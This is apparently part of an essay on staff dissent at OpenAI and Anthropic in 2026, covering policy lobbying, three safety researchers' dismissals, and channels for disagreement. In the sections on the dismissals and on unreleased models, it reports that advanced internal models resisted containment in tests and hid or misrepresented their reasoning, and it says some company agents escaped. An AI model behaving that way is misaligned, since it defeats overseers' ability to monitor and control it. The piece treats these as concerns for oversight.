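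Such an organisation could give a mission some of the force it lacks when leaders can rewrite it alone. But it would represent only the staff who join, and they may be the ones most worried about AI. A coalition that claims to defend the mission for everyone would need to consult colleagues who disagree with it, as the company should have done when drafting the mission.

### Researchers' influence on OpenAI's policy

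Some OpenAI researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped to push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages.

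OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its policy. People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation: executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they could no longer avoid. All of these pressures favored the same policies in 2026, so nobody can tell how much the researchers contributed to the outcome. Those who claim influence may also overestimate it, and a company has reason to play it down.

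The influential researchers were few and highly paid, so their views are a poor guide to what the whole staff thinks. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A small group can be right about a danger everyone else has missed, but only an anonymous survey would show whether the group had its colleagues' support.

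### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the week beginning 28 September 2026. Reports give different dates because the company made two announcements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) covers the first, made on 1 October. On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter, OpenAI said in a second statement that it had dismissed them the week before.

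The dispute began over new model designs that might write out less of their reasoning. Current models often write theirs out, which lets researchers catch some bad behaviour by reading it. Balesni and Korbak had raised concerns about the new designs, and Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Balesni posted the proposal in a Slack channel that included Pachocki, that he helped to write a similar one, and that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

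On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found disappearing Signal messages between Greenblatt and some of the researchers. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

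OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the company's full statement of 9 October, which described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter had covered. OpenAI also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, according to NPR's report, published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

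The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, said managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

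OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the company found a real breach but would have treated a less critical employee more leniently. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages or opened an email by mistake. The company had tolerated a lot of criticism before. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

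Secrecy can serve safety as well as profit. A leaked design might help a less careful company, and Pachocki worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. But outside evaluators can't check a company that tells them nothing, so staff with a safety mission may need both to share information and to protect it. Someone who leaks confidential information for the sake of safety may fully endorse the mission and still make AI less safe.

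Clear rules would help, and Korbak has asked for them. Anthropic announced in the autumn that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. A researcher can follow that rule without guessing, but it excludes architectures, which Balesni and Korbak most wanted outsiders to scrutinize.

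The dismissals could discourage dissent whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included working with outside evaluators and supporting open discussion. But if staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, their safest course is to avoid everything the three did, including the parts OpenAI says it encourages.

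### The dispute over unreleased models

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that by November many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models hard to contain in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

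Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. Six days later, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first major stage of building its next model, until at least January.

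The sources were a small and probably worried group, so their account shows that the dispute was real but not how many staff took each side. One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies, which would protect the public from misuse but also give a few companies sole use of very powerful systems. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An OpenAI employee who believes AGI should benefit all of humanity could argue for either side, so the dispute was not simply between careful researchers and greedy managers.

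### Channels for disagreement

Companies offer staff ways to object without going to a reporter. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows any employee to report a possible violation under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the officer who oversees the policy, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. California law now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for some safety concerns.

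These channels suit an employee who thinks the company has broken a rule. They are less useful to someone who thinks the rule is wrong or who, like Coxon, objects to a strategy that breaks no rule. Such people mostly rely on staff meetings, conversations with executives, and Slack, where nobody has to answer a post. Balesni used several of these.

Outsiders know little about how often staff use the formal channels or what happens afterwards. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and testing, and that staff had worried about security and monitoring before some of the company's agents escaped. If the report is accurate, an audit would have to establish who heard the warnings, what they decided and whether they told the employees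 why.

The US State Department has run a channel for disagreement about policy since 1971, when many diplomats opposed the war in Vietnam. Diplomats can send a dissenting message to senior officials, who are supposed to give a substantive reply but don't have to change the policy. The department's rules forbid reprisals. An AI company could similarly guarantee a written answer within two weeks to any 20 employees who object to a launch or a change in strategy. Staff could read the objection and the answer with design secrets removed, and an outside evaluator could read them in full. The company could publish how many objections it received each year and how many changed a decision.
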